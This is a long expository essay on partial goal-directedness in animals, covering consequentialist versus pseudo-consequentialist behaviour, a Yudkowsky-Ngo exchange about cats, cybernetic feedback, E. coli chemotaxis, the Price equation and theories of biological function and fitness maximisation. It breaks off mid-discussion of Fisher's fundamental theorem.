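# Partial goal-directedness in animal behaviour and what makes a system an agent

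## The question and the terms it needs

Goal-directedness is the organisation of behaviour around an end, such as food, a mate or safety. Almost every animal shows it in some form. It is much less clear how many animals can predict the results of their actions, and natural selection, which shaped them, works without foresight. Researchers who study partial goal-directedness want to know how much of an animal's behaviour depends on predicted results, what else can make behaviour look aimed at an end, and when it is right to call the animal an agent, meaning a system that acts rather than one that things merely happen to. Work on these questions comes from learning theory, comparative psychology, evolutionary biology and the philosophy of action, and more recently from agent foundations, a branch of AI research in which people look for a mathematical account of agency.

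A cat hunting a mouse turns towards a rustle, freezes, creeps closer, runs, grabs and bites. *Making fetch happen*, a paper on cats and dogs that retrieve objects, divides the predatory sequence into search, pursuit and capture, which include finer steps such as orienting, stalking, chasing and the killing bite. We can say that the cat did all this in order to catch the mouse, but "in order to" is ambiguous. Perhaps the cat pictured a caught mouse and chose the movements that would bring it about. Perhaps cats that moved like this ate better and left more kittens, and this cat inherited the pattern. Or perhaps this cat had pounced in similar ways before and it worked.

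An animal's goal can be harder to identify than it seems. Adamec (1976), in *The interaction of hunger and preying in the domestic cat*, deprived six cats of food for 48 hours and determined which of six foods, including tinned beef, salmon and freshly killed rat, each liked best. He then let each hungry cat eat a preferred food for 45 seconds before bringing in a live rat four feet away. Every cat stopped eating, crossed to the rat and attacked it. If the cats killed only to eat, they would have had no reason to leave the food.

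*TNR and conservation on a university campus*, a paper on trapping, neutering and returning stray cats, cites this work as showing that predation is independent of satiation. That claim goes a little beyond the evidence, because the cats tested were hungry. The paper also suggests that a full cat might kill because doing so may raise fitness in some settings or serve as a "contingency plan" for the future, though the cat itself need not be planning.

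*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the same difficulty with tennis. A player who wins a match may have aimed to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time, and the match alone does not show which. The paper concludes that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, only a sign of how well a formal model fits a system. One can disagree with that conclusion and still follow its practical advice to separate the possible goals, as Adamec did with eating and killing.

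### Consequentialists and pseudo-consequentialists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, calls a system "consequentialist" if it chooses what to do by predicting the results, whatever its goals are. Moral philosophers use the same word for the view that an act is right or wrong according to its results, but Yudkowsky's sense has no moral meaning.

*Consequentialist cognition*, a reference page he wrote on Arbital, defines such a system as one that does X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome Y that it prefers. The system must therefore forecast the outcomes of the actions open to it, prefer some outcomes to others, and choose on the basis of both. When forecasts are uncertain, ranking the outcomes is not enough, because the system must also weigh a small chance of something very good against the near-certainty of something fairly good. For that it needs a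 utility function, which gives each outcome *o* a number *U(o)*. It then takes the action *a* with the largest expected utility, the sum over outcomes of *P(o | a)* × *U(o)*.

A chess program that searches many moves ahead meets the definition, but only within chess. People can chain predictions across domains. For example, a person can predict that a move will win a game, that winning the game will win a tournament, and that they can then use the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk.

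Pseudo-consequentialist behaviour serves an end without any such forecast. It happens because similar behaviour had that result before. Arbital's example is the spider's web. We can say that spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, but no step in the process needs to predict that they will, since natural selection kept the spiders whose webs had worked. Arbital treats a rat that has learned a maze the same way, because the rat may just be repeating the turns that led to food last time. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* describes something similar in artificial learners, which it calls implicit goal-directedness. A rule that maps situations directly to actions can drive the world towards some state without representing that state internally.

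The two kinds of system can look the same from outside as long as their surroundings don't change. When the surroundings do change, a predictor with an accurate model can respond before the change does any harm, while a pseudo-consequentialist keeps doing what used to work. Arbital gives the example of human birth control. Sex led to offspring in ancestral conditions, and contraception now prevents this, but our genes are still the ones those conditions selected.

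### The squirrel, and two kinds of "why"

Yudkowsky had been using the word in this sense since at least 2007, when his essay *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* described how a male squirrel's eating a nut can lead to offspring. The squirrel digests the nut and stores some of its calories as fat, lives off the fat through the winter, and mates. Months after he ate the nut, a female bears young that carry half his genes. Yudkowsky wrote that only human brains can imagine a chain of causes that is so long and abstract and crosses so many domains, though he allowed that chimpanzees can work backwards through a short chain of locked boxes. He asserted rather than demonstrated that no other animal can do this, but the claim is very plausible for a chain that ends in reproductive success.

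There are two good explanations of why a squirrel eats a nut. The historical one is that squirrels that ate nuts left more descendants, and it includes every step from eating to reproducing. The other describes the mechanisms now at work in the animal, and it can stop at the first steps, with hunger and a taste the squirrel likes. Biologists call the historical kind of explanation "ultimate" and the mechanistic kind "proximate", and the two are compatible.

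Inferring an animal's goals from the evolutionary function of its behaviour, or the reverse, leads to mistakes. Eating nuts leads to offspring, but that doesn't show whether squirrels want offspring. Nor does a squirrel's ignorance of genetics show that it predicts nothing, since it might foresee what is inside the shell while knowing nothing of the spring. The distinction also makes Adamec's cats easier to understand. Cats may well have a disposition to kill because killing gets them food, yet once a live rat triggers that disposition, it can take priority over eating.

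### Where in the cat?

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed cats in a long written conversation about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Ngo first said that the visual cortex does impressive work, but that he would call it pattern recognition rather than a search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that no animal is only a visual cortex. Ngo then asked whether non-human animals search for high-scoring results at all. Yudkowsky pointed to the parts that control movement, which in a cat have to find motor plans that end with a caught mouse.

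Ngo asked whether the consequentialism was in the stretch between recognising the mouse and sending the signals to the muscles. Yudkowsky replied that everything from the eyes to the limbs is the whole cat, and that the whole cat is "a baby consequentialist" because it still ends up with the mouse when its surroundings vary. He was willing to say that more of the consequentialism lay outside the visual cortex than in it. But he warned against looking for it part by part, because someone could inspect every neuron in turn and find it in none.

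His fuller answer was that nothing he had read made it obvious that cats have imaginations that plan across domains. He said their consequentialism comes in bits and pieces that evolution embedded all over them. When a cat misses a mouse, many places in its brain change slightly. Later the cat uses the adjusted pieces as if looking up an answer, without searching for one at that moment. The pieces all promote catching mice because past catches and misses shaped them. Nate Soares, who moderated, paraphrased this as the view that the cat's apparent consequentialism is caused partly by its brain and partly by its evolutionary history.

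Ngo concluded from this that living things have three levels of consequentialism: evolution, reinforcement learning (repeating what brought reward) and planning. Yudkowsky accepted the three items but rejected the word "levels". In his view, there is evolution, and there are local rules that evolution left in animals because they promoted fitness in the past, such as updating on success or failure and searching through visualised plans. When Ngo's written summary called evolution "one source" of consequentialism, Yudkowsky corrected it to "the ultimate" source, and he described reinforcement learning as an outcome of evolution rather than a second source.

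Ngo's list is the more useful of the two for designing experiments. Selection, reinforcement and planning respond to change at different speeds, so an experimenter can change one thing and see how soon the behaviour changes. If the cat's usual path to the mouse hole were blocked, a planner might take another route at once, a learner would need to fail a few times first, and a lineage that could neither learn nor plan would need generations. But Yudkowsky was right about the word. Evolution produced both learning and planning, so it is not a lower level beneath them, and a single pounce may involve both.

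Yudkowsky called the cat a baby consequentialist because it gets similar results in varied surroundings. A cat could do that by predicting what will happen, or by constantly correcting its course by sight and hearing, which requires no prediction. A long record of caught mice therefore doesn't show whether the cat is a consequentialist or a pseudo-consequentialist by the stricter definition on Arbital. The exchange does not settle the question, since neither man cited an experiment on cats and both admitted that their knowledge of neuroanatomy was shaky.

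Ngo's broader complaint was that Yudkowsky deferred too much to one very high-level abstraction. Yudkowsky answered that this might be how it feels not to grasp the abstraction. In an interview with Filan (2022), *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo said he had underestimated how far Yudkowsky's position rested on a few deep ideas that fit together. He compared them to the intuitions that precede a scientific theory, which nobody can yet make precise. If that is a fair description, "consequentialist" is a good word for posing questions about animals, but answering them requires narrower tests.

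### Ways of being partial

An animal can fall short of the full consequentialist in any one of several respects without falling short in the others.

Its time horizon may be short. According to the 2007 essay, birds do not learn which wing-beats result in more eggs because this would take too long. A bird can learn from a lurch because the lurch immediately follows the wing-beat. Reinforcement mostly links an action to what follows it closely, so a distant payoff can influence learning only through whatever evolution made rewarding.

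An animal's competence may also be narrow. Yudkowsky mentions the beaver, which builds dams using specialised abilities but has no general ability it can apply to other problems. Within its domain, such an animal may do as well as any planner.

Behaviour can also be insensitive to changed values. Suppose a rat has learned to run a maze for a certain food, and has since come to find that food repellent. If the rat runs as briskly as before on the next trial, its running does not depend on what the food is now worth to it, even though the route still leads to the food.

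Preferences may be inconsistent, so that one choice undoes another. In Yudkowsky's example, a trader pays five apples for something on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday, then swaps the oranges for four apples, and ends up with one apple fewer. Yudkowsky calls the opposite quality coherence, and sees it even in a cat that crosses a room without tripping over itself. This stretches a term from the theory of choice a long way, since a cat can walk well and still have inconsistent preferences about where to go.

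Finally, the work of pursuing a goal may be divided among parts, none of which pursues the goal alone. There is direct evidence for this, mostly from mice. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments on the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that turns sensory signals into orienting movements. One type of cell there detects prey and starts the approach, while another keeps the mouse accurately turned towards its prey during the chase. *Circuits for State-Dependent Modulation of Locomotion* describes a similar split in the pathways from the central amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation. One pathway speeds up the pursuit, and a separate one works the jaw and steadies the neck.

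Dog breeding also gives some support to Yudkowsky's bits-and-pieces account. *Making fetch happen* reports a theory that some breeds fetch because their grabbing bite has become exaggerated while their killing bite is weak or missing. If breeders can strengthen one step of the hunt and nearly remove the next, the steps do not all depend on a single representation of dead prey. This does not rule out prediction, because an animal could still use a forecast to decide when to start the steps. Zhao and colleagues also note that hunting is innate but improves greatly with experience.

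### Neighbouring terms

Several disciplines have their own terms for these differences, and some of the terms conflict. Learning theorists, for example, use "goal-directed action" only for something much narrower than goal-directedness in general.

| Term | Meaning | What it might look like in a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Organisation of behaviour around an end, in any sense | Any of the behaviour described below |
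| Target-seeking behaviour | Behaviour that reaches the same end state from many starting points and after disturbance, whatever the mechanism | The cat closes on the mouse whichever way the mouse swerves |
| Goal-directed action | An action that depends on knowing what it produces and on how much the animal now wants that outcome | A cat that presses a lever for fish stops at the next opportunity after fish eaten elsewhere has made it ill |
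| Habit | A learned response that a situation triggers, whatever its outcome is now worth | The cat goes on pressing |
| Foresight | Representing an outcome that has not happened yet and letting it guide present action | The cat waits at a hole because it expects a mouse to come out |
| Planning | Comparing possible courses of action by their predicted results before acting | The cat compares where a chase and an ambush would each end, then picks one |
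| Blind optimisation | A process that raises some measure by keeping what worked, without representing the measure or the future | Better stalkers leave more kittens, and stalking improves over generations |
| Fitness | Expected contribution to later generations, counting effects on relatives where these matter | Kittens, and sometimes the kittens of kin |
| Model-free control | Choosing by stored values of actions | Pouncing from this spot has a high value because it has paid off before |
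| Model-based control | Choosing by a model of what each action leads to | The cat pounces to the left because its model has the mouse bolting that way |
| Intentional stance | Predicting a system by assigning it beliefs and desires and assuming that it acts rationally on them | An observer reasons that the cat wants the mouse and believes it is under the sofa, so it will wait by the sofa |

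## Reaching a target despite disturbance

In the mid-twentieth century, several scientists and philosophers proposed that purpose, in both animals and machines, is simply target-seeking behaviour, such as a cat chasing a mouse and turning whenever it swerves. The proposal was attractive because anyone could check it by watching a system and interfering with it, without first settling what goes on in an animal's mind.

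### Steering by error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, reports that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that reduce the gap between the present state and a goal.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defined behaviour very broadly as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that a motionless object "behaves" in this sense if other things move around it. But Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also defined narrower classes. Active behaviour draws on the object's own energy, and purposeful behaviour is active behaviour that an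 observer can interpret as directed at some final condition. They admitted that this was vague, and their examples are clearer than the definition. A clock runs in an orderly way but does not move towards a final state. A gun can serve a purpose, but it can equally well fire at random. A homing torpedo counts as purposeful because signals from the target keep changing its course.

This arrangement is negative feedback. The system's behaviour depends on its margin of error, the difference between its present state and the goal, and each correction opposes the error. The corrections must be the right size. If a machine following a moving light corrects too far, it overshoots, receives a stronger signal from the other side, and swings wider each time. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared this with patients with a damaged cerebellum. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings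 more and more as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) thought that an animal could use feedback without predicting anything. In their view, an amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. They called the cat's chase first-order prediction. Hitting a moving target with a stone was second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

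A cat that runs to meet its prey further along the prey's path hasn't necessarily extrapolated that path. It could also reach the meeting point by closing in while keeping the prey at a constant bearing, as long as both animals hold their speed and direction. To do this, the cat only has to correct any change in the bearing, which is negative feedback.

### Later definitions

Philosophers later stated the idea without reference to any particular mechanism. In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff looked at the match between action and circumstances. A gunner who turns the barrel left to follow a target would have turned it right if the target had gone right. Because a single hit could be luck, the match would have to hold over a range of cases. In 1953, R. B. Braithwaite emphasised the size of that range. The more varied the circumstances in which a behaviour reaches its goal, the more plastic it is.

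In the 1970s, Ernest Nagel required goal-directed systems to have both plasticity and persistence, as Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Plasticity means that the system can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points. Persistence means that internal adjustments keep it on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's standard example was the body's regulation of the water content of blood, which stays near 90%. He added a third requirement, about the independence of the variables involved, to exclude marbles and similar objects.

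Alex Flint, an AI researcher, gave a similar definition in 2020 in terms of dynamical systems. An optimising system has a small target set *T* of possible configurations inside a larger set *B*, called the basin. The system tends to move into *T* from anywhere in *B*, and it still does so after a disturbance that leaves it inside *B*. A system is more robust if it can withstand larger disturbances and more kinds of them.

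Flint counted everything involved as one system, so a building crew, their materials and the site together form a system that tends towards a finished house. A growing tree also qualifies, since it can send up a new trunk after someone fells it, though no part of the tree optimises the rest. A satellite does not qualify, because a nudge leaves it in a new orbit. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because it keeps water in but can't bring spilled water back.

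### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* needs little equipment to find its way to water richer in nutrients. It swims by rotating helical filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell along a fairly straight "run". When one or more reverse, they leave the bundle and the cell "tumbles" into a new, largely random direction.

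Berg (1988) shows the track of one cell that made 26 runs in about 30 seconds, at roughly 20 micrometres per second. *Run and tumble chemotaxis in a shear flow* (2008) gives average durations of about 1 second for a run and 0.1 seconds for a tumble. Taute, Gude and colleagues (2015), in *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope*, followed 2,551 swimming cells of the same strain and found shorter runs of 0.64 seconds, longer tumbles of 0.19 seconds and a mean speed of 40 micrometres per second. They attribute the higher speed to differences in the growth or swimming medium. Some of the disagreement may come from definitions, since *Run-and-tumble dynamics of Escherichia coli is governed by its mechanical properties* warns that studies may define a tumble differently.

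In a uniform solution, the chance that a run will end in the next moment stays constant, but in a gradient it varies. The cell's chemistry in effect compares the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid serine, over the past second with the concentration over the three seconds before that. If the concentration has risen, the cell is less likely to tumble, so its runs up the gradient last longer.

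A small example shows why this is enough. Suppose that a cell can swim only up or down the gradient, and that each tumble is equally likely to leave it facing either way. It swims at 20 micrometres per second and tumbles for 0.1 seconds. Its average run lasts 1.0 seconds when it is heading down and, let us assume, 1.2 seconds when it is heading up. It then covers 24 micrometres on an average run up and 20 on an average run down. One of each, with two tumbles, gives a net speed of

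(24 − 20) ÷ (1.2 + 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 1.7 micrometres per second.

That is only a twelfth of the cell's swimming speed, and half the runs still go the wrong way, but the cell advances 100 micrometres a minute, or about fifty body lengths.

In three dimensions, the net speed up the gradient is *v* × ⟨cos *θ*⟩, where *v* is the swimming speed, *θ* is the angle between a run and the gradient, and the average gives longer runs more weight. Sideways runs contribute little, which slows the climb. But a tumble turns the cell by only 62° on average, so a cell that was heading up tends to keep heading roughly up. *Persistence of direction increases the drift velocity of run and tumble chemotaxis* (2007) reports that this speeds the climb. Poor measurement does little harm. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) derives that in a shallow gradient, errors that are as likely to be too high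 as too low make some runs too long and others too short, and these effects cancel out on average.

The cell also has to cope with a huge range of concentrations. If its receptors responded to the concentration itself, they would saturate in rich water and could not register any further improvement. Adaptation prevents this. Attractant lowers the receptors' activity *A*, which makes tumbles rarer. Enzymes then slowly attach methyl groups to the receptors, and this brings the activity back up. In the simplest model, the amount of methylation *m* changes in proportion to the gap between the activity and its resting level *A*₀:

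d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*A*₀ − *A*)

Methylation therefore adds up past errors, which is why engineers call this integral feedback. It stops changing only when *A* equals *A*₀, so in any steady concentration the cell returns to its usual tumbling rate. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that a leading model of the system has this structure, and argued that some form of integral control is necessary for adaptation to stay exact when protein amounts vary. The same loop makes the comparison over time possible. According to *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, it acts as a differentiator, so its output tracks how fast the concentration is changing.

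This loop holds the receptors' activity steady and has no set point for the cell's position. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) describes a second loop through the outside world, in which each tumble changes where the cell swims and therefore what its receptors detect next. If a current sweeps the cell away, it follows the same rule from its new position, so it has both plasticity and persistence. But it has no signal for how far it still has to go, so it only loosely fits Rosenblueth's "margin of error".

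The cell does not represent the gradient. It keeps only a chemical trace of the last few seconds. Water that has been getting richer usually keeps getting richer for another second or so, and the cell has evolved to follow a rule that exploits this, so it doesn't need to forecast the change.

### Marbles, pendulums and thermostats

A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the side, and rolls back if someone pushes it, so it seems to have plasticity and persistence too. Flint accepted this and called a ball in a valley a weak optimising system, weak because a low barrier would stop it. A robot added to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. *Defining optimization* raises the natural complaint that most such definitions include any simple attractor (a state a system settles into), whereas people care about optimisation because it is unusual or impressive.

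Whether a pendulum passes the test depends on friction. In air, it settles at its lowest point after any push, so it passes. Without friction, a push would leave it swinging more widely forever, and it would fail for the same reason as the satellite.

Rosenblueth and colleagues could deny that a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl is goal-directed, because it supplies no energy of its own. Nagel, following Sommerhoff, required the controlling variables to be independent of one another. The marble fails this requirement because, once it is moved up the side, gravity and the slope fix the force that brings it back. A heated house meets the requirement because no law of physics makes a boiler start when an open window lets the temperature fall, so a thermostat has to link the two.

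*E. coli* passes Nagel's test. Lecuit's *Chemotaxis 1* reproduces a 1967 paper in which Armstrong, Adler and Dahl isolated 40 mutants that swam well but did not gather where the attractants were. One of these mutants created a gradient by consuming the serine around it, but still swam at random. Swimming in a gradient therefore isn't enough to make a cell climb it, and the normal cell must also have some link between sensing and swimming.

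Okasha calls the independence requirement somewhat obscure, and it is hard to make precise. While a thermostat is working, the temperature determines whether the boiler runs, just as the marble's position determines the force on it. The temperature and the boiler are independent only if we imagine the thermostat disconnected. That is easy to imagine, and mutation has in effect done it to the bacterium, but it turns the requirement into a test of how the system is built, whereas Nagel wanted a definition in terms of behaviour. I think the change is an improvement, because the marble has no separate link that could be removed.

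Flint's retargetability test classifies systems in almost the same way and is easier to apply. We can give a thermostat a new target by turning its dial slightly, but we would have to reshape the bowl to give the marble a new target. Neither test shows where a target comes from. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object that flames, hurricanes and thermostats keep to stable patterns as cells do, but the norms behind that stability do not all have the same source. They conclude that returning to an attractor is not enough for agency, which also depends on how a system is organised.

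### The goal that is not there

An animal can seem to pursue a goal that is absent. A cat may wait for an hour at a hole with no mouse in it, and in Okasha's example, a salmon heads for the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up. Yet Rosenblueth and his co-authors held that signals from the goal must direct goal-directed behaviour at some point, and the cat can't receive such signals when there is no mouse.

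One can sometimes rightly reply that the real goal is something that is present. Lecuit also reproduces experiments from 1969 in which Julius Adler found that *E. coli* mutants gathered around the sugar galactose even though they could not metabolise it. Normal cells ignored glycerol, although they can live on it. The cells were steering by particular chemicals, not by nourishment, so a mutant that reaches galactose has still reached its target. But the reply doesn't work for the cat, because if its goal were just to sit by a hole, it would not pounce when a mouse came out.

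Another reply is that the cat would have caught a mouse if there had been one. But it would also have caught a vole, so this doesn't show that its goal was a mouse. Okasha thinks that, in general, a system's actual behaviour falls far short of determining which goal, if any, it has. He thinks it more promising to look inside the system for a state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. A thermostat's dial is a very simple version of such a state, since it stays set to 20 degrees even if the house has no roof and the room never gets that warm.

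### Guidance from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea explains goal-directedness by something outside the system. In his account, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that guides it, as a food gradient guides a bacterium. Because the field extends well beyond the bacterium, it can still guide the cell after the cell strays, and it can guide cells that start in other places. This explains both persistence and plasticity. Both come in degrees, and *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* notes that Lee and McShea treat them as separate measures, persistence as resistance to disturbance and plasticity as insensitivity to the starting point.

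McShea's account is right that a bacterium in uniform water has no gradient to climb. It can also explain the missing mouse, because McShea treats wants as large-scale states within an animal that guide its smaller movements, and a want can be present when its object is not. But gravity surrounds the marble in much the same way as a gradient surrounds a bacterium, so the account must either count the marble as goal-directed or add a condition that excludes it. The mutants are a more serious difficulty. They swim in the same gradient as normal cells but don't climb it, and normal cells don't respond to a gradient of glycerol. Which fields can guide a cell therefore depends on the machinery inside it. McShea can agree that the machinery is necessary, but then the field is only part of the explanation.

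### Correction without foresight

Target-seeking is a real difference between systems, and it can be tested by disturbing them. A nudged billiard ball ends up somewhere else, while a displaced bacterium resumes its climb up a chemical gradient. But to show that a system has foresight, we would need evidence that it represents an outcome of its action before that outcome happens. Even an internal goal state is not enough. A thermostat's dial sets the temperature at which the boiler stops, but nothing in the thermostat represents what will happen if the boiler runs.

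Feedback can work without forecasts when the present situation gives a usable sign of improvement. It works less well when conditions have to get worse before they improve. If a barrier lies across the gradient and the only way round it first leads down the gradient, *E. coli* will get past only if its random tumbles happen to take it that way. This kind of steering can't explain an animal that promptly turns away from visible food to go round a fence, although the animal might have learned the detour by trial and error.

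## How natural selection produces behaviour that looks purposeful

*E. coli* swims towards nutrients by following a rule that suits the water it lives in, although nothing in the cell represents why the rule works. Natural selection produced the rule, and it doesn't represent anything either. Selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary in their traits, offspring tend to inherit their parents' traits, and some of these inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves.

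In a hypothetical population of bacteria that swim and tumble at random, an error in copying DNA alters one cell so that a rise in nutrients slightly delays its next tumble. This cell spends a little more time in nutrient-rich water and divides sooner. Its daughters inherit the altered gene and also divide sooner, so after many generations most of the population carries it. Another copying error in any of these millions of carriers might then improve the timing of the delay, and the improved version would spread in the same way.

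The only consequences that affect the cell's design are therefore those its ancestors' behaviour has already had. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, the philosopher Dennett (1993) stresses that selection can only filter existing variants. A useful variant may spread once it exists, but the need for it does not make it appear.

### The Price equation

George Price worked on the Manhattan Project and at IBM before he took up evolutionary theory in London, where he found a very general way to write down what selection does. As Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains, the equation compares a group of parents with their offspring and gives the change in the average value of some character, such as antler size:

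Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a parent's value for the character, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the average from parents to offspring. A parent's relative fitness, *w*, is its number of offspring divided by the average number, so *w* averages 1. The covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*. Selection in Price's equation is this covariance, which is positive if parents with high values tend to leave more offspring. Δ*z* is the average value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own value, and E stands for the average over all parents. The term E(*w*Δ*z*) covers transmission, meaning any systematic difference between parents and offspring.

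Suppose four water fleas, which can reproduce without mating, each spend the day at a different depth in a lake where fish hunt near the surface.

| Mother's depth *z* (metres) | Daughters | Relative fitness *w* | *w* × *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The mothers' average depth is 2.5 metres. The average of *w* × *z* is 13.5 ÷ 4 = 3.375, so the covariance is 3.375 − (1 × 2.5) = 0.875. Suppose daughters stay 0.2 metres shallower than their mothers. The transmission term is then −0.2, and the average depth should rise by 0.875 − 0.2 = 0.675 metres, to 3.175. Averaging the daughters' depths directly gives the same answer, since one lives at 1.8 metres, three at 2.8 and four at 3.8.

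Price also showed that the covariance equals the variance of the character multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating fitness to the character. For the water fleas, that is 1.25 × 0.7 = 0.875. If all the fleas lived at the same depth, or if depth were unrelated to the number of daughters, the product would be zero and there would be no selection.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is true of any population and predicts nothing by itself. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know this, and that a general definition of selection is useful in the same way. He is right, but the covariance doesn't show whether the deep fleas did well because fish could not see them, because the water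 was cooler, or by luck. Using expected offspring instead of actual offspring removes luck, but finding the cause takes further research.

### Functions, and reasons that nobody has

If fish are the cause, biologists will say that the function of diving is to avoid fish. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that "the function of X is Z" means that X is there because it does Z, and that Z is a result of X's being there. A heart is there because it pumps blood, not because it thumps, so pumping is its function and the thumping sound is a side effect.

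This definition applies too widely. A stick in a stream might hold back some water, which then pins the stick against a rock. The stick is there because it holds back water, but it hardly has the function of doing so. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander's selected-effect accounts avoid such cases by defining a trait's function as whatever effect it had in ancestors that led natural selection to preserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) explains that many philosophers also want an account of function to allow for malfunction. Selected-effect accounts do, because a heart too damaged to pump still descends from hearts that selection preserved because they pumped.

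One objection is that William Harvey knew what hearts do in 1616, long before anyone had heard of natural selection. Millikan answered that she was giving a theory of what functions are, not an analysis of what people mean by the word. This seems fair, since people could also identify water before they knew its chemistry. Deciding how far back in a trait's history to look is harder. Feathers may have spread first as a display, then for warmth and later for flight. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that only recent selection should count, though critics doubt that anyone can say how recent. Christie and colleagues objected in 2022 that a trait may help its bearers while rare and harm them once common, so no single effect explains why it is there. Okasha thinks this matters less if such populations usually settle into a stable mixture.

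Robert Cummins offered a rival to the selected-effect account. He held that a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. His account suits fossils, whose history of selection is usually unknown. But it doesn't allow for malfunction, and it isn't meant to explain why a trait exists. Explaining why an animal behaves as if it had a purpose therefore requires the selected-effect account, at least as part of the answer.

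The function of a behaviour may also differ from the target the animal steers towards. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Larry Wright had argued that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can check with artificial lamps. But this behaviour probably helped their ancestors because dim water hid them from predators. We should expect the plankton to sink away from a bright lamp even in a tank with no fish.

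In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, Dennett compares the food sieve of a caddis fly larva with a lobster trap. The two have similar features for similar reasons, but the makers of lobster traps understood most of those reasons and could explain them to others. Neither the larva nor anything in the process of selection has represented the reasons for the sieve. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales". His other example is the cuckoo chick, which pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and gets more food as a result, without needing to know that it will.

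Speaking of a reason that nobody has is harmless if it is short for a claim about history, namely that chicks which evicted eggs got more food and therefore left more descendants. Evidence could show that claim to be false.

### Does selection maximise anything?

Textbooks of behavioural ecology often assume that natural selection maximises fitness, but most population geneticists doubt it. Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, distinguishes four claims and argues that none of them implies any other. Two are about a population's average fitness: that it is at a maximum whenever the population stops evolving, and that selection reliably raises it until then. The other two are about individuals: that a population stops evolving only when every organism has the best form and behaviour available to it, and that selection reliably moves the population towards that state.

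The claims about averages go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 pictured evolution as a climb through a landscape. Each position stands for a set of gene frequencies, and height stands for average fitness. Even if selection always led uphill, it could leave a population on a low peak when a higher one exists. To reach the higher peak, the population would have to cross a valley, where carriers of each intermediate variant leave fewer offspring. A planner could accept that loss for a later gain, but selection cannot.

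Sickle-cell anaemia shows how average fitness can be as high as possible while many individuals are far from the best. People with two copies of the sickle-cell allele, a variant of a haemoglobin gene, have the disease. One copy protects against malaria. Suppose that people in a malarial region mate at random, and that fitness is 0.9 for those with no copies of the allele, 1 for those with one copy, and 0 for those with two. Let *q* be the frequency of the sickle allele and *p* = 1 − *q* the frequency of the normal one.

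A sickle allele meets a normal partner with probability *p*, giving its carrier a fitness of 1, and otherwise meets another sickle allele, giving 0. Its average fitness is therefore *p*. A normal allele's average fitness is 0.9*p* + *q*. Frequencies stop changing when the two are equal:

*p* = 0.9*p* + *q*, so *q* = 0.1*p*, which gives *q* = 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

The balance is stable, because the sickle allele does better than the normal one when it is rarer than this and worse when it is commoner. Average fitness is then

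0.9*p*² + 2*pq* = 10/11, or about 0.91.

No other allele frequency gives a higher average fitness. The best genotype, with one sickle allele, has a fitness of 1, but only about 17 per cent of newborns have it. This genotype cannot breed true. If everyone in one generation had it, half their children would too, a quarter would have no sickle allele and a quarter would have two, so average fitness would fall from 1 to 0.725.

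In this model, selection still raises average fitness, from 0.9 without the sickle allele to 0.91. But that result holds only under restrictive conditions, such as a single gene, random mating and fitnesses that do not depend on how common each type is. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes in which selection lowers average fitness and evolution stops far from any peak in average fitness. This can happen because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so an allele that helps a parent may harm a child who inherits it with different versions of other genes.

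Average fitness can also fall when the value of a trait depends on what others do. For example, a tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light. Once they have all grown taller, each gets about as much light as before but uses more energy to grow and maintain its trunk.

In his fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930), the geneticist R. A. Fisher showed that the change in average fitness due to changes in gene frequency equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. This variance is the part of the variation in fitness explained by adding up the average effects of individual alleles. It is never negative, so the theorem seems at first to imply that average fitness cannot fall.

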